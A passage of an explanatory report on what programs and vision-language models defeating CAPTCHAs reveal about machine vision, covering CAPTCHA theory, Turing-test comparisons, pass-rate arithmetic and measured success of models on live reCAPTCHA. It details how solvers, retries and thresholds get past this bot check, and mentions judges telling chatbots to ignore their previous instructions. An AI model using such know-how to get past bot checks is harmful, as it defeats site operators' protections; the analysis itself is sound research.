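# What CAPTCHA Defeats Show About Whether Machines See as Well as Humans

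## What a CAPTCHA is and what its defeat was expected to show

A CAPTCHA is a test that website owners use to let people in and keep programs out. A program generates and grades the test. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Most people know it as a grid of street photographs in which they must click every square that contains a traffic light. When a new kind of CAPTCHA appears, most people can pass it but programs cannot. Programs now pass most of the common kinds, and commentators often take this as proof that machines see as well as people.

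An outside provider usually makes and marks the puzzle that a website shows. The largest provider by far is Google, with reCAPTCHA. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) traces the exchange for a visitor buying concert tickets. The ticket page loads a script from the provider, along with a key that identifies the site. The script contacts the provider, which may send back a puzzle. The visitor's browser then returns the answer and a record of behaviour, such as mouse movements and timing, and the provider issues a token, a string of characters that encodes its estimate of the risk. Finally, the ticket seller's server sends the token and a secret key to the provider and asks for the verdict. According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, a guide for site developers, the reply is little more than "true" or "false". A token expires after two minutes and works only once.

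The site decides how to act on the result. It normally lets the purchase go through after a pass. If the visitor fails, the site can block the request or ask for further proof, as Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google's reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures* describes, and a visitor who needs a new token can run the check again. The verdict therefore concerns a whole visit, and the answer to the puzzle is only one factor in it.

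### Origins

The idea of a CAPTCHA is older than the name. In *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript of the 1990s, the computer scientist Moni Naor proposed that a web service should set each visitor a problem before handling the visitor's request. The problem should be easy for people, but the best known programs should fail on a non-negligible fraction of the instances. This requirement is modest, because the problem need not be one that no program could ever solve.

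*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) credits the search engine AltaVista with the first practical system. AltaVista wanted to stop programs from registering web pages, so it asked visitors to read slightly distorted characters. Its engineers applied for a patent in April 1998. The system worked well, but they had designed it only to defeat off-the-shelf optical character recognition, the software that turns pictures of print into text.

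Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and Nicholas Hopper of Carnegie Mellon University, with John Langford of IBM, introduced the CAPTCHA in 2000. Their 2003 paper supplied the theory and described an example of the abuse that made such a test attractive. In November 1999, the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Companies that gave away email accounts had a more serious problem, because programs were signing up for thousands of accounts every minute. Yahoo adopted a test designed by the team that required visitors to read a distorted word.

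### The main kinds

The first CAPTCHAs used distorted text, in which the visitor types letters that a program has warped, crowded together or partly covered. Image selection followed, in which the visitor picks the pictures that contain a named object, such as a street sign. In sliders and spatial puzzles, the visitor drags a piece into a gap or turns an object upright. Background scoring uses no puzzle and rates visitors based on their browser, their device and how they use the page.

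All of these were in use when Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most popular websites by hand for *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, creating accounts where they could. They found reCAPTCHA on 68 sites, sliders on 14, distorted text on another 14 and game-like puzzles, such as rotating an image, on nine. Twelve more sites showed no puzzle but had the word "CAPTCHA" in the page's code. These counts are lower bounds, because the team did not try every function of every site. Some large sites still used distorted text, although automated tools were reading it with over 99% accuracy by 2014, according to the same paper.

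The figure for reCAPTCHA needs careful interpretation because the service includes several different checks. A visitor who ticks the "I'm not a robot" box may pass at once or may get a grid of images, depending on how suspicious the visit looks. A later version returns a score without any action by the visitor, according to Google's *Choosing the type of reCAPTCHA*. In *Choose the appropriate key type*, Google now advises sites to prefer the score and warns that advances in computer vision are making CAPTCHAs "less useful" for telling people from programs.

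Google's 2026 experiments rely even less on eyesight. One asks visitors to wave or make another gesture at a camera, and the software reduces the video to 21 coordinates of the knuckles, according to Google's *Hand gesture verification*. Another checks the visitor's phone. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme*, objects that this check will let companies shut out people who run independent versions of Android. Only solving the puzzles is evidence about whether machines can see; passing either of these checks, or "beating reCAPTCHA" by earning a good background score, is not.

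### The win-win argument

The 2003 paper took its reasoning from cryptography. Cryptographers seldom have a proof that a code is unbreakable. Instead, they choose a problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as factoring a 1024-bit number, and show that anyone who broke the code could also solve the problem. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence. In their main examples, a program picks an image, distorts it at random and asks for the original or for the name of what it shows. They proved that any program that passed such a test often enough could be used to solve the underlying problem. They considered a problem "hard" if no current program could solve it and the people working on it agreed that a solution was difficult to find.

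A CAPTCHA is therefore a win-win. If nobody breaks it, websites have a way to tell people from programs, and if somebody does, the field gains a solution to a useful problem. Breaking ordinary cryptography has less benefit, since a fast way to factor large numbers would mainly help people who want to break codes. A program that recognises distorted images could help a museum curator identify the painting in a visitor's photograph, or help copyright owners find altered copies of their work. Even programmers with bad intentions would advance AI research by attacking the test.

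The argument requires the test's code to be public, so that an attacker lacks only the random choices behind each puzzle. The 2003 paper describes a test that draws paragraphs from a large secret book and asks whether they make sense. This test might separate people from programs quite well, but the paper does not count it as a CAPTCHA, because anyone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI. Google keeps reCAPTCHA's code closed, so reCAPTCHA does not strictly qualify either. A defeat of reCAPTCHA may still reflect real progress in vision, but the 2003 proof does not guarantee it.

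The authors also did not expect their tests to last. They argue that, on a mechanistic view, nobody can prove that a program is unable to pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is a program that passes it. They add that researchers have eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess. A CAPTCHA is a precisely stated, widely known problem that spammers can make money by solving, so by the authors' reasoning it was likely to be defeated.

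### From a solved problem to human sight

In the paper's sense, a successful program solves a narrow problem, defined by a particular stock of images and a particular set of distortions. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed Yahoo's test with a probability of roughly 0.8. Von Ahn and colleagues found this encouraging and regarded it as significant progress in text recognition generally. They also pointed out that no formal proof connected passing Yahoo's test with reading text under other distortions, and they urged researchers to "strive for solutions that generalize".

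Concluding from this that machines see like people requires three more assumptions: that the puzzle is a fair sample of what vision involves, that the program would cope with other samples, and that it works in something like the way human vision works. The 2003 paper asserts none of them. In October 2013 Vicarious, a start-up in San Francisco, came close to asserting all three. It announced that its software solved text CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with success rates of up to 90%, and described this as the first time a machine had achieved a "distinctively human act of perception". In Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*, the co-founder Dileep George called the CAPTCHA a good test because it was representative of many problems in general perception. He went further in HotHardware's *Artificial Intelligence Startup Vicarious Says It Can Defeat CAPTCHA Security*,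 where he said that solving CAPTCHAs in a general way had required the company to understand how the brain does it.

The same news coverage reported the first difficulty with these claims. Popular Science noted that the software could not handle the house numbers from Google Street View that Google had just added to reCAPTCHA. According to The Independent, Google had switched to numbers to make the test easier for people to read. The newspaper also quoted von Ahn, who was unworried because CAPTCHAs would switch to something else, such as pictures against a distorting background, if programs could read the letters. That reply makes sense only if a program that reads warped letters cannot be relied on to recognise pictures.

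Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* classed the result as "narrow artificial intelligence", along with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The magazine took chess to show that a machine can match or beat people at a narrow task without having their wider abilities, while von Ahn and colleagues took it to show that well-defined problems are eventually solved. A reader who accepts both points should expect machines to solve CAPTCHAs eventually, without expecting them to gain human-level vision as a result.

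A program can defeat a CAPTCHA without reading the puzzles as well as people do. The Vicarious announcement used the common convention that a CAPTCHA is broken once a program solves 1% of its puzzles, because an attack can work even if most attempts fail. According to Inside Science, the solver that the company's researchers published in 2017 read reCAPTCHA's text puzzles with 66.6% accuracy, far above that threshold but below the 87.4% that people achieved.

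### Three meanings of "as well as people"

Much of the disagreement over such results comes from using one phrase for several claims. It helps to separate these claims using a CAPTCHA's challenge distribution, which is the range of puzzles it can produce and the probability of each. For Yahoo's early test, the distribution included every word the program could select and every way it could distort that word.

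Score parity means that a machine scores as well as people on one fixed distribution of challenges. Similarly, a tourist who has memorised the directions from a hotel to the railway station may make that trip as quickly as a local taxi driver, and timing them on it would show no difference.

A machine has transfer parity if it still scores as well as people when the puzzles change in ways that do not trouble people. Vicarious's program lacked transfer parity when the puzzles changed to house numbers.

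Process parity is the claim that a machine reaches its answers, and makes its mistakes, in the way people do. A satellite navigation system can cope with a closed street as well as a taxi driver can, but it may direct the car down a flight of steps, which no local driver would attempt. Two local drivers may well make the same mistake as each other, such as heading for a short cut that closed last year. Arrival times would not reveal this difference, so one has to compare the routes, especially the wrong turnings.

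The distinction between score and transfer has become harder to apply since 2013, because many recent attempts on CAPTCHAs use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can answer questions about a picture in words. Such a model can try a puzzle zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of that task. A program trained on thousands of puzzles from one generator may score well because of that training. A zero-shot success is better evidence of a skill that carries over, although the model's vast collection of training images may have included similar puzzles. Score, transfer and process parity each require different evidence, and the rest of the report tests them in turn.

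## How a CAPTCHA differs from a Turing test and a reverse Turing test

Beating a CAPTCHA is not the same as passing a Turing test, although the full name of CAPTCHA includes the words "Turing test". Both tests are meant to tell people from machines. In a Turing test, a human judge asks the questions and can base each one on the previous answer, whereas in a CAPTCHA a computer asks them and doesn't adapt them to earlier answers. The lack of follow-up questions limits how much passing a CAPTCHA can show.

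### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version researchers usually run today, a machine and a person each try to convince a human judge that they are the human.

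The judge may ask anything that can be typed. Turing's examples include writing a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solving a chess problem and adding 34,957 to 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. An instant, correct answer might reveal that the respondent is a machine, so a machine that imitates a person well sometimes has to hide what it does better than people.

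Turing chose typed messages to separate a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. The judge cannot see, hear or touch the contestants, and the contestants receive only text. The original test therefore never requires a machine to see, which is the ability an image CAPTCHA tests.

In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People sometimes quote the 70% as a pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, points out that it was a forecast about future machines. Turing's criterion was the comparison with the game between a man and a woman.

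### Two meanings of "reverse Turing test"

The phrase "reverse Turing test" has two main meanings, because the Turing test has two roles that can be reversed. In one meaning, a machine replaces the human judge. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* says this is why people often call a CAPTCHA a reverse Turing test.

In the other kind of reverse Turing test, a person tries to pass as a machine. Turing expected the person to do badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. He used the example to raise an objection to his own test, that a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail to imitate one. He thought the objection was strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well.

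Other uses of the phrase "reverse Turing test" keep appearing. *RogueAI* (2026), for example, applies it to a game in which a person must work out which of two chatbots has instructions to deceive. From here on, a reverse Turing test means one in which a machine judges whether the test-taker is human.

### The two tests side by side

| | Imitation game | CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A person | A program |
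| Follow-up questions | The judge can build on any earlier answer | Each puzzle is normally a fresh random draw |
| Format | Public rules, but a free choice of questions | A fixed kind of puzzle, with public code under the 2003 definition |
| Length | Several minutes; five is the usual limit | As short as possible |
| What counts as passing | The judge does no better than chance at picking out the person | Enough correct answers to reach a preset mark |

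The last row matters because the machine competes against a real person in every round of the imitation game, whereas a program taking a CAPTCHA only has to reach a pass mark. The makers of a CAPTCHA have to measure people's performance separately. Under the definition by von Ahn and colleagues, a stated share of the population must succeed more often than a stated rate, and only an experiment can establish whether they do. The result also depends on who takes part, since colour-blind people may do badly on puzzles that rely on colour.

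A program also does not need to act like a person to solve the puzzle. Background checks may penalise inhuman speed, but the puzzle itself does not penalise a program for recognising a blurred bicycle that most people would miss.

### Why follow-up questions matter

After a candidate correctly clicks every traffic light in a street photograph, a human judge could ask which light faces away from the camera, then which one a bus in the photograph would hide if it moved forward. The judge could also follow up on any odd answer. Each question can take the candidate further from what it has practised, whereas a traffic-light CAPTCHA can only produce another grid. Passing the CAPTCHA therefore shows only that the candidate can handle the range of challenges its generator produces.

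Setting more puzzles of the same kind does not help. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates what a sample can prove with a dartboard that has a red region of unknown size. If 75% of randomly thrown darts land in the red, the region is probably large, and every extra dart makes this more certain. Similarly, if a program can solve fewer than half of the problems in some range, the chance that it will solve more than three-quarters of *k* problems drawn at random from that range is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 problems and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

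This reasoning suits a CAPTCHA better than a conversation, because the generator chooses at random and a human judge does not. A CAPTCHA can therefore give a very precise estimate of a program's accuracy, but only on the kind of puzzle its generator produces. A program's score on a thousand grids of traffic lights is little evidence of whether it could read a bus timetable. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest making a CAPTCHA stricter by requiring more than one correct answer in a row. If a program solves 10% of the puzzles, requiring two cuts its chance of passing to 1%, but the test has the same limit because both puzzles come from one generator.

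Follow-up questions also make it harder to pass from memory. Shieber discusses a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test just by looking up replies, and Block concluded that passing cannot be enough for intelligence. Shieber accepts that such a machine is conceivable but argues that nobody could build it, because the storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With only ten possible questions at each turn, a ten-turn conversation could take ten billion different courses, whereas ten unrelated puzzles drawn from a stock of ten would require only ten stored answers.

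Real CAPTCHAs can distort their images in too many ways for a program to store every version. But a program can still specialise in one kind of puzzle, and this is much safer if the subject is guaranteed never to change.

Machines can ask follow-up questions. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models interrogate one another. The judge in each game was a model that had to decide whether it was talking to another copy of itself or to a different model imitating it. There was no fixed list of questions, yet the models' scores broadly agreed with standard benchmarks. The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA would also allow several rounds of interaction. The obstacle is marking the answers, because a CAPTCHA program has to produce each puzzle together with its solution. This is easy when the program distorts a known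 image and much harder when it generates a new question about a photograph.

A judge that asks probing questions can still misidentify its partner. In one of the games Mitropolsky and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.6 asked its partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether it was exaggerating its "Claude-ness". Gemini admitted that one of its earlier answers had been theatrical. Claude found the admission impressive and decided that it was talking to another Claude.

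### Whether passing a Turing test shows more

The best-known recent result only partly supports the idea that follow-up questions make passing the imitation game stronger evidence than passing a CAPTCHA.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judge and as human contestant. The judge chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Over 1,023 games, judges who faced OpenAI's GPT-4.5 chose it over the person 73% of the time, and those who faced Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B chose it 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

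A success rate near 50% could mean that the judges were guessing, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges chose it as the human only 23% of the time, which shows that they could spot a weak imitator. More time did not help judges much against stronger models. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has also passed a three-party test in Finland.

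The judges, however, made little use of their freedom to ask probing questions. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who typed something bizarre or told the contestant to ignore its previous instructions were the most accurate, but few tried this. Jones and Bergen caution that these people may just have been better judges. Either way, the range of abilities a Turing-test pass covers depends on what the judge asked, and small talk may test less than the format allows.

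The instructions to the models also mattered a great deal. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by tricks. A model has to seem more human than about half of the real people it is compared with, and they argue that superficial style could not achieve this. It is not clear why not, since judges mentioned linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason, and the real contestants had no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same instructions. They are more persuasive when they conclude that the test measures how well a contestant fits the judge's idea of a human, and that intelligence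 is only part of that idea. Judges were especially accurate when they picked a contestant as human because it did not know something.

According to *RogueAI*, few researchers now take success in casual imitation games as strong evidence of intelligence, because fluent text has become too common to be a good sign of thought. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) adds that the classical test covers only a narrow slice of natural conversation. That slice is still much wider than a single kind of puzzle, and passing under hostile questioning would be impressive. But a CAPTCHA has the advantage of marking answers as right or wrong, so a charming reply doesn't help. And an image CAPTCHA at least tests vision, whereas GPT-4.5's 73% came from text alone and is no evidence that it could see.

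### The Visual Turing Test

*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) presents a test made up of connected questions about a picture, with answers that can be marked objectively. Computer vision was improving quickly, and Stuart Geman told Brown University (2015) that it might be time to "raise the bar". He said in Neuroscience News' *Researchers Develop 'Visual Turing Test'* that researchers tend to "teach to the test", so it might be wise to choose a test just beyond what current systems can do.

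The test consists of yes-or-no questions about photographs of city streets. A program called the query engine generates the questions. The first might be whether a marked part of the picture contains a person. If it does, the next is whether exactly one person fits the description, so that later questions can refer to that individual. Those questions might be whether this person is carrying something and, once the engine has identified a second person, whether the two are talking. A human operator supplies the correct answer to each question or rejects the question as ambiguous. The vision system then answers the questions one at a time and is given the correct answer to each before it receives the next.

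The engine tries to ask questions whose answers the system cannot guess from the earlier answers. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brothers explore future of visual Turing tests* (2015), Donald Geman called this unpredictability the "key property" of the questions. The engine consults a collection of street photographs that people have already labelled. Broadly, it finds the photographs that fit the answers so far, and a question is suitable if its answer would be "yes" for about half of them. A system that knew what streets usually contain, but could not see this street, would get about half of such questions right.

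This test demands much more than a CAPTCHA grid, because a system has to keep track of particular people and vehicles and how they relate to one another. But it needs a human operator, and its questions come from a fixed vocabulary about one kind of scene. Its follow-up questions are also more limited than Turing's, because the operator's correct answers determine the sequence before the vision system takes the test, and the system's own answers cannot change it. If the system says that a pedestrian is carrying a bag when her hands are empty, the engine marks the mistake and goes on to the next question, whereas a human judge could ask what colour the bag is.

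## What a CAPTCHA pass rate measures

A CAPTCHA has no follow-up questions for an odd answer, so it measures only how often a program passes. News of a defeat usually gives a single percentage, which can be either per-challenge accuracy or a session pass rate. Per-challenge accuracy is the share of individual puzzles that the program answers correctly. The session pass rate is the share of visits that end in acceptance, after any retries the site allows. With retries, a program with 58% per-challenge accuracy can have a session pass rate above 90%. Comparing the program with people also requires a human baseline, which is people's score on the same puzzles under stated conditions.

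### The 2003 definitions

Von Ahn and colleagues set out exactly what a CAPTCHA has to achieve. In their notation, V is the test and A is whoever takes it, whether a person or a program. The success of A over V is the probability that V accepts A:

Succ(A, V) = Pr[V accepts A]

Chance enters on both sides, because the test picks a puzzle at random and the test-taker may guess.

A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the human population passes it with probability greater than β. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.9, at least 80% of people must each pass more than 90% of the time. A single average would be less informative, because it could be high even if a minority of people almost always failed.

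An AI problem is a triple (S, D, f). S is the set of instances, such as every distorted word that Yahoo's early test could show. D gives the probability of each instance, and f gives its correct answer. At least some people must be able to solve the problem, but the definition doesn't limit how long they take. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it always finishes within time τ and answers correctly with probability at least δ on an instance drawn from D. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and AI researchers agree that one would be hard to find.

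A test V is defined as an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if any program with success greater than η could form part of a solution to some (δ, τ)-hard problem. So β is a lower bound on the human score, and η is an upper bound on program scores for as long as the problem stays unsolved. A program defeats the test by exceeding η, even if it scores below β, so people may still do much better than programs on a CAPTCHA that has been defeated in this formal sense.

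The definition treats the challenge distribution D as fixed, and δ is an average over it. Changing the words or distortions creates a new problem with its own D. But real services change. Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues point out in *CAPTCHAs* that reCAPTCHA has no definite version, because it runs as a central service that changes over time. A claim to have broken it can therefore refer only to one moment.

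Whether a problem counts as "hard" also depends on the date, because the word means hard according to the researchers of the time. A problem can stop being hard when someone writes a better program, even if the puzzles stay the same. Von Ahn and colleagues still thought that relying on such a problem might be more reasonable than relying on the difficulty of factoring, which a quantum computer could overcome.

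### Repetition and the size of the gap

If factoring 1024-bit numbers becomes feasible, cryptographers can switch to 2048-bit numbers. AI problems have no comparable size to increase, and the nearest substitute that von Ahn and colleagues offer is repetition. The site gives each visitor *m* new puzzles in a row and accepts those who pass more than *k* of them. If people do better than programs by any margin, *m* and *k* can be chosen so that the test admits nearly all people and almost no programs. Von Ahn and colleagues call this gap amplification.

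Suppose that people pass a single puzzle 90% of the time and a program passes 60% of the time. The site now requires at least 8 passes out of 10, so *m* is 10 and *k* is 7. For a visitor who passes each puzzle with probability *p*, the chance of admission is the sum of the chances of exactly 8, 9 and 10 passes:

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

For people, this comes to 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, or about 93%. For the program, it comes to 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006, or about 17%. The gap has grown from 30 percentage points to 76. The table adds a stronger program and two other rules.

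| Rule for admission | People who pass 90% of single puzzles | Program that passes 60% | Program that passes 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One puzzle | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 93% | 17% | 82% |
| At least 16 of 20 | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| At least 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 94% | 99.7% |

Against the stronger program, even 20 puzzles achieve little. The number of rounds that a site needs is of order

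ln(1/ε) / (β − η)²

where ε is the error rate that the site will tolerate, both in turning people away and in letting programs in. The actual number can be much smaller, but the formula shows what drives it. Cutting the tolerated error from 10% to 1% only doubles the expression, whereas halving the gap quadruples it. A gap of 5 points instead of 30 makes it 36 times as large. With no gap, repetition separates nothing, because people and programs then have the same chance of admission under every choice of *m* and *k*.

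The number of rounds therefore measures how far apart people and a program are on one kind of puzzle. It is more informative than the word "defeated", which applies both to a program that has just exceeded η and to one that has overtaken people.

Few websites could make visitors solve ten puzzles in a row. In the user study by Searles and colleagues, Google's image puzzles took people between 15 and 26 seconds on average, so ten would take about two and a half to four and a half minutes. Repetition can also exclude people who are only mildly disadvantaged on a single puzzle. The 93% assumes that everybody passes 90% of single puzzles, but someone with poor eyesight who passes 70% would get in only 38% of the time under the 8-of-10 rule.

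### What retries do

Most sites let a visitor who fails try again, whereas gap amplification requires many passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *COGNITION* (2025), a study of how well AI models solve CAPTCHAs, uses this formula to estimate success over repeated attempts from single-attempt results. It warns that the calculation holds only if the success rate stays fixed and the solver does not adapt after a failure.

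Suppose a program solves 58% of single puzzles and gets three independent tries. It fails all three with probability 0.42³, or about 0.07, so it gets in about 93% of the time. People who solve 90% of single puzzles would get in 99.9% of the time. Allowing three tries narrows the gap from 32 points to about 7, although the program's vision has not improved.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, measured both kinds of pass rate on reCAPTCHA, which has two main types of image puzzle. In one, the user sees nine separate pictures and selects those that contain, say, a fire hydrant. In the other, the user sees a single photograph cut into 16 squares and selects every square that contains part of the object. The researchers collected 1,000 puzzles from live websites, and a human annotator marked the correct answers. They then tested free vision models that had not been trained on CAPTCHAs.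 A model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase got every picture right in 58% of the nine-picture puzzles, and an object detector got every square right in 43.5% of the 16-square puzzles.

Next, they ran the same two models on live reCAPTCHA, allowing up to 20 puzzles per session. reCAPTCHA accepted 463 of 500 sessions, a session pass rate of 92.6%. The close match with the three-try illustration is a coincidence, because the sessions mixed both types of puzzle and the number of attempts varied. The median successful session took three puzzles and the average took 4.8. Sivakorn and Gottlieb give a different illustration, in which five independent tries would succeed about 94% of the time at the lower accuracy and 99% at the higher. They also describe theirs as a simplified model, not a measurement.

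Retries are only part of the explanation, because the marking also changed. In the offline test, one wrong square out of 16 made the whole answer wrong. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, Google is more lenient and may, for example, accept squares that show a motorcycle's rider when the puzzle asks for motorcycles. Their offline figures also measure agreement with an annotator's key, and a square containing only the edge of a bumper may have no clearly correct answer.

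The program was accepted in 463 of the 500 sessions, or 92.6%, but those sessions used 2,931 puzzles, about six for every acceptance. Dividing acceptances by puzzles instead gives 16%. That isn't the program's accuracy either, because Google can demand another puzzle after a correct answer. The reported percentage depends heavily on whether the researcher counts sessions or puzzles.

It is unclear how many of the 37 failed sessions were failures of vision. Sivakorn and Gottlieb first attribute them to Google's risk system, which kept rating the sessions as suspicious and sending more puzzles until they reached the limit. They then call the 16-square puzzles the main cause of failure, because sessions with only nine-picture puzzles succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for sessions in which at least half of the puzzles had 16 squares. That comparison is weaker evidence than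 it looks, because Google chose the puzzles, perhaps partly according to how suspicious it rated the session, and a session that ended quickly had fewer chances to include a 16-square puzzle.

The offline results also show why the distribution D matters. The object detector solved 73% of the 16-square puzzles about buses but none of the 24 about pedestrian crossings, which are flat patterns on the road. If Google dropped pedestrian crossings, the detector's overall accuracy on these puzzles would rise from 43.5% to about 47% without any change in the detector.

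### When a CAPTCHA counts as broken

A program can usually try again after failing, so security researchers call a CAPTCHA broken even when programs pass it far less often than people do. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) proposed that programs should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts, while people should succeed about 90% of the time. They warned that even a 90% success rate for people and 1% for programs might not be good enough.

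They estimated that hiring people to solve the puzzle at email sign-up added at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message. By the lowest estimates, spammers spent or earned about 0.0025 cents per message, and many spent or earned five to ten times as much. Spammers could therefore afford to pay people, and a program would be attractive once it cost less per solved puzzle than a hired person, however often it failed.

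More recent prices lead to the same conclusion. *COGNITION* cites prices of 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle for services that employ human solvers. To undercut a price of one cent, a program that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts must cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per attempt, while a program with a 1% success rate can cost anything under a hundredth of a cent.

A program can exceed the 1-in-10,000 threshold without analyzing the image. An early test that Yahoo used drew its words from a list of about 561, so a random guess from the list would succeed about once in 561 attempts. Chellapilla and colleagues note that this is more than enough to break the test by their standard. The 2003 theory excludes such guessing because it covers only solutions that do better than always giving the most likely answer.

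Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, considered the 1-in-10,000 goal too ambitious, partly because random guesses can succeed. They called a scheme broken once a program reached 1% precision, the same threshold that Vicarious later used. Precision is the share of attempted puzzles that the program answers correctly, and coverage is the share of all puzzles that it attempts. A program that attempts only the easiest tenth of the puzzles and gets half of those right has a precision of 50%, even though it solves only 5% of the whole set. Websites often limit attempts from one internet address, so an attacker has good reason to skip hard puzzles.

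Bursztein and colleagues also asked for a test set of at least 1,000 puzzles that the program had never seen. To reach the 1% mark, it would then need at least ten correct answers, so one easy puzzle could not decide the result. By their standard, the team's own program broke 13 of 15 text CAPTCHAs from popular websites. It solved Wikipedia's about a quarter of the time. Baidu's and Skyrock's counted as broken even though the program solved them only 1% to 10% of the time.

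According to Baecher and colleagues, the developers of reCAPTCHA used a third threshold, 5%, but the right figure depends on what the website is protecting. Advertising in blog comments, for example, does less harm than a break-in to someone's email. All three thresholds are measures of security, used to judge whether the puzzle still keeps out enough programs to be worth the trouble. Comparing a program's vision with a person's requires knowing how well people do on the puzzles.

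### The human baseline

People do worse on CAPTCHAs than their usual description as "easy for humans" suggests. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 puzzles of kinds then used on real websites. The workers solved Google's image puzzles correctly about 81% of the time, and the site's difficulty setting made almost no difference. On puzzles from hCaptcha, a rival service, accuracy was 81% at the easy setting and 71% at the hard one. The study has no accuracy figures for sliders and rotation games because the companies that run them do not reveal whether an answer was correct.

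The paper compares these results with the success rates of programs and suggests that programs can outperform people on all these types. But the team took the programs' rates from earlier papers, whose dates appear in the last column below, and did not run any programs on the puzzles itself.

| Puzzle | People in the 2023 study | Programs in earlier papers | Date of the program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
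| reCAPTCHA images | 81% | 85% | 2020 |
| hCaptcha images | 71–81% | 98% | 2021 |
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% | 2013 |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 71–85% | 100% | 2016 |

The people and the programs therefore faced different samples of puzzles, in some cases many years apart. For reCAPTCHA's images, the difference is only four points, and a change in the mix of puzzles could easily account for it. The gap for distorted text is larger, but much of the apparent human error was probably people ignoring capitalization. The team showed each text puzzle to three participants and used their agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. Agreement on moving letters rose from 62% to 90% when uppercase and lowercase counted as the same answer, and agreement on partly covered letters rose from 50% to 73%.

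The tick box figures are even odder, since ticking a box requires hardly any vision. The table's accuracy range of 71% to 85% is probably the rate at which Google let people through without showing them any pictures. Google showed only the box to 85% of participants at the easy setting and 71% at the hard one.

A pass rate also depends on who takes part. Searles and colleagues say that their results describe people who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs, and many people are not. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end. Those who find the puzzles hard may be more likely to leave, in which case the results would overstate human ability. Practice also affects how well people do. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 reCAPTCHA users over 13 months and found that they got better at the tick box challenge with more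 attempts.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave 200 nine-picture puzzles to a stronger program, Claude Sonnet 5, a vision-language model made by Anthropic. It got 95.5% of them completely right, which is good evidence that it can recognise common street objects. This score can't be compared directly with the 81% for people in the 2023 study, because Google marked the people's answers, while the model's were marked against an annotator's key and it had no time limit. A fair comparison would give people and the model the same puzzles, marking and time limit.

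Claude Sonnet 5 got 50.5% of the 16-square puzzles completely right. Most of its mistakes involved one to three squares at the edge of an object it had found, or a doubtful case such as whether to count a second, more distant vehicle. All-or-nothing marking treats these answers the same as one that misses the object. People might also disagree with each other about these squares, so we can't tell whether 50.5% is poor without human scores on the same 200 puzzles.

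### Passes and failures with other causes

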